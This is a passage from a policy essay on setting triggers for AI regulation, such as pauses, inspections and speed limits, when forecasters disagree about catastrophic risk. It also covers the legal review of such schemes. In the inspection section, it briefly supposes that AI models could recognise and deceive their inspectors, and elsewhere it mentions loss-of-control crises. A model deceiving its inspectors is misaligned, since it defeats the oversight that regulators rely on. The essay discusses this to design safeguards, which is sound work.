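| Two of five | 8% | 9% | 3% | 17% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5% | 16% | 23% |

Correlation between models reduces false alarms under the any-model rule but removes most of that rule's protection against missed dangers. Under the majority rule, it increases both kinds of error. If the models always responded identically, every rule would have a 10% false-alarm rate and miss 30% of dangers, so the government would gain nothing by consulting more than one model. Requiring two warnings out of five seems a sensible compromise if the models are fairly independent.

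The false-alarm rates also depend on how often the models produce estimates. If the estimates were monthly and independent, the any-model rule would almost certainly give a false alarm within a year, while the majority rule would have about a 10% chance of giving one. Real monthly estimates would overlap heavily, so both chances would be lower.

People stop responding to warnings that keep proving false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, estimate that the villagers in Aesop's fable should have run to help whenever the chance of a wolf exceeded 10%, so up to nine in ten alarms could have been false without the boy doing anything wrong. In their model, compliance falls as false alarms increase, so the best warning threshold can be far above the cost-loss ratio (C ÷ L). In one case, the ratio is 1% but the best threshold is about 30%.

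An AI company could not lawfully ignore a compulsory pause, but legislators could repeal it after a few false alarms. New York's mayor dropped his own school rule after 11 days. Raising the threshold for a pause might not help much. Roulston and Smith find that when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%. A government would probably gain more by reducing the cost of each false alarm.

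### Designs that tolerate disagreement

#### Cheap steps first

The cost-loss rule gives a different threshold for each measure. The three steps below are illustrative. Each adds to the ones before it, and a catastrophe is again assumed to cause a loss of 40 units.

| Step | Added cost | Added share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and incident reports | 0.01 | 2% | 1.25% |
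| Outside audits and stronger security | 0.1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Pause | 1 | 50% | 5% |

Forecasts of 0.5%, 3% and 20% now justify the first two steps under all three pooling rules. Only the pause depends on which rule is used. The drawback is that a government may take the easier steps to avoid the pause, and a sudden jump in AI ability could make those steps useless before any government reaches the pause.

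A smoother version of a trigger is a limit on the pace of development. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that gains more from a technology's success than society does, or suffers less from its harms. The regulator caps how far the company can scale the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly what it wants. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society.

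The cap is also the only policy offering this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. But the proof assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is good. It addresses hidden information and bad incentives, but not where to set the cap when forecasters start from different probabilities.

#### Separate levels for starting and stopping

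If the pooled estimate runs 4.8%, 5.3%, 4.7% and 5.2% over four months, a single threshold of 5% starts two pauses. A law could instead start a pause above 5% and end it below 3%, as Report 9's simulated lockdowns began at 100 intensive care cases and ended at 50. Companies would then not have to repeatedly stop and restart training runs. However, if the estimate settled at 4% during a pause, the pause would continue even though 4% is too low to start one.

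#### Expiry dates

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. An expiry date for an AI pause would similarly force politicians to decide again with newer evidence, and would prevent an old threshold from staying in force only because nobody had repealed it. But a company can wait for a known end date, collecting better algorithms to use as soon as the pause ends. The pause would also end by default if the legislature were deadlocked, which is likely if forecasters still disagree.

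#### A forecast that starts an inspection

A high forecast could trigger an inspection without stopping the company's work. The company would have to pause only if inspectors found evidence of danger. If inspectors report danger in 90% of cases heading for a catastrophe and in 10% of other cases, a report of danger multiplies each forecaster's odds of catastrophe by nine, and a report of no danger divides them by nine.

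| Forecast before inspection | After inspectors report danger | After they report none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 22% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

The forecasters still disagree widely, but the choice of pooling rule no longer matters. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds are all above 5% after a report of danger, and every individual forecast is below 5% after a clean report.

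This design is the most promising, provided the forecasters accept the inspection as evidence. A forecaster who thinks models can recognise and deceive their inspectors will barely lower a 20% forecast after a clean report. Inspections also take time, and inspectors cannot examine a model that does not exist yet.

#### Measures worthwhile under every forecast

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the lawyers Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing capacity and security standards for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

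Even the least worried of the three forecasters should accept some measures. A 0.5% chance of losing 40 units is an expected loss of 0.2 units, so a measure that averted a tenth of it would be worth up to 0.02 units, or a fiftieth of the cost of a pause. But if the 20% forecaster is right, the same measure reduces the expected loss only from 8 units to 7.2, so a programme limited to what all three accept can be worthwhile but far too small.

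### Preparing without agreeing on a date

*Robust decision-making* is a method for choosing a policy without first settling on a forecast. Analysts test each option across many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer an option that does tolerably well in nearly all of the futures. They also agree on signs that should prompt a review. They often compare options by *regret*, the difference between an option's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

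The table gives the expected cost of three policies under each forecast, including any remaining catastrophe losses. The inspection costs 0.05 units and is as accurate as the inspection described above.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.5% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Pause at once | 1.1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Inspect, and pause if inspectors report danger | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

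Inspecting first is best or nearly best in every column, with a maximum regret below 0.1, compared with 0.9 for an immediate pause and 3.3 for doing nothing. If inspectors could detect only half of real dangers, though, inspecting first would lead to a loss of 6.2 units in the last column, 1.2 more than an immediate pause. Pausing at once would then have the smallest maximum regret. The dispute thus shifts from probabilities to how well inspections work, which researchers can at least study by hiding known dangers in test models.

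In *capability-based planning*, a government works out what it must be able to do in a crisis, instead of which crisis is most likely. Here "capability" means something a government can do, not an ability of an AI model. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain the method's appeal with a British example. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had predicted roughly the right kind of disaster. But it had not prepared for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19.

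Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they looked for scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They chose scenarios for variety, not likelihood. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model, and asked three questions about each one in each scenario:

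- Does it apply?
- Could the government use it in time without special preparation?
- Does the response fail without it?

They also rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then rank the capabilities by whichever rule it prefers, such as favouring those that help in many futures or those with no substitute in the worst ones. In the pilot, most rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top, so officials who disagreed about risk could have agreed on those priorities. But a rule that counted only decisive actions ranked containing deployed models well above mobilising institutions.

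The pilot is too small to guide spending. It covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, the research team assigned the ratings itself, and no capability had more than two ratings. The scenarios also fitted rapid AI progress better than slow progress, so choosing them built a forecast into the exercise. Still, the method suits the long preparations that a trigger depends on, such as giving inspectors training and legal powers before a warning arrives, whenever that is.

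### Objections to acting early

#### The most alarming forecaster rules

If any one model can trigger regulation, or if the trigger is the mean of a small panel's forecasts, a single pessimistic forecast can stop an industry. Requiring a second warning reduces this risk, as does letting one warning start only an inspection, but neither helps if the whole panel is biased in the same direction. Winter and Bullock add that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against grave risks without waiting for proof, offers little guidance on what to regulate when the risks are uncertain.

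The computer scientist and technology entrepreneur Ion Stoica objects to restrictions on capability more generally. He argues by analogy in the title of his article, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026). Governments do, however, license pilots and control explosives before anyone has caused harm. His analogy is a stronger argument against bans than against inspections.

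#### Waiting may be irreversible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but a handful of chips can run it afterwards. Barnett therefore considers the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He says the same of algorithmic progress, which by various estimates cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

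A government can end a pause that it began too early, but it cannot recover the medical research or income lost in the meantime. Acting too late is still harder to correct, because a government may be unable to control a dangerous model after its release. This difference is a reason to track AI chips and build inspection capacity now. It supports an immediate pause only if the last chance to act is close, and Barnett accepts that nobody may be able to tell when that chance will pass.

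#### Pauses cost a lot and rivals may not pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines whether a government can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In its main scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government allows 12 months of delay because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits. Even if a company put all its computing power into that research, it would need about 17 months to meet the limit. The government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

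In one policy that Gan models, a company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its models at the original pace. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which is unusually worried about AI, so the results are a better guide to how the trade-off works than to its size. Gan also points out that, whatever the inputs, a risk limit holds the danger constant and lets the delay grow. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety does the opposite, so a legislature has to choose whether it would rather misjudge the delay or the danger.

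Rivals abroad may not accept either limit. Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Lifland and colleagues reply that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That probably reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, but some would remain because Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries.

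The policy writer Anton Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in the subtitle of an essay for his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. According to a critic's summary in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one of his reasons is that present conditions are unusually good, with several companies at the frontier and liberal democracies in control of the chip supply, and a pause could end in worse conditions. This is a fair argument against a long pause with no plan, but a weaker one against an inspection of a few weeks.

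#### Elected officials should decide

A fixed trigger can force a decision that no responsible politician would make at the time, and voters cannot remove a formula the way they can remove a minister. However, politicians choose the formula before they know which company it will affect.

A legislature could combine the two by having the measure start automatically and letting a minister suspend it. The minister would have to publish reasons, and legislators would vote within a month. The safeguard would then apply if nobody acted, and anyone who wanted to ignore a warning would have to do so publicly. The minister might still suspend every pause, but voters would know who was responsible.

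### Choosing forecasters and defending the choice in court

To keep a government from picking forecasters who suit it, a law could require it to appoint them for fixed terms before they make any estimates under the scheme. The government could perhaps draw lots among people with good scores on short-range questions. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already requires federal advisory committees to have a balance of viewpoints and, in most cases, to meet in public.

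American law also limits the power of private panels. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding rules for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme in which a private company projects the costs of a telephone and internet subsidy fund, and regulators, who have the final say, use the projections to set the charge that telecoms companies pay. A panel of AI forecasters would be legally safest if an agency could likewise reject its forecast.

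Courts would review a threshold in a statute fairly lightly, since Congress usually needs only a rational basis for regulating business. They would look more closely at a threshold set by an agency. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must consider the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its decision. The agency would have to explain why it used the mean instead of the median, and why it trusted a forecaster whose estimate was 40 times a colleague's.

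The agency would not have to prove that its model was right. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted regulators' assumption that stored nuclear waste would not leak, and told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of a general model of how gases spread for a chemical that is solid at room temperature. A company could similarly argue that a forecasting system tested on elections and product launches had no rational connection to biological disasters.

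Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. If Congress let an agency stop an AI model that posed an "imminent" danger, a court, not the agency, would ultimately decide what "imminent" meant. A law that specified a probability and a time period would leave less to interpret.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court had to deal with conflicting expert advice. It upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court held that governments may act before they have proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also held that they must give scientific reasons of comparable quality when they depart from their experts' advice.

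Abaluck's sealed and anonymous evaluators would be hard to defend under any of these standards, because a number alone is not an explanation and a company can hardly challenge a model it cannot identify. Courts do examine trade secrets privately, so a judge could read the sealed records, but the company's lawyers would need some access too.

### Regulating by type of company

A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by making company size the trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. Accountants can check the previous year's spending, and nobody has to predict what a model will be able to do. SB 53's heaviest duties already depend on a company's revenue.

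Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but bad management at a bank can make a sound product risky overnight. AI developers can likewise create dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, for example by failing to protect an important algorithm from theft or by combining several weaker models.

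A trigger based on company size also avoids awkward definitions. With a compute threshold, regulators must decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A trigger tied to dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, because finding one brings new duties. A company already covered because of its spending has less reason to avoid looking.

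One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so evasion would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. If the cost of a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, close to the lowest estimate Barnett cites, work that cost $1 billion would cost about $37 million three years later. The spending threshold therefore itself relies on a forecast that the most dangerous developers will also be the biggest spenders.

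For now, that forecast is much safer to rely on than a predicted date for superintelligence. It is enough to justify reports, audits and inspectors at the largest companies, which most of the designs above need anyway. But it cannot determine when a covered company should stop training, because a company that spends $2 billion on a model meets the same condition whether the model is harmless or dangerous.
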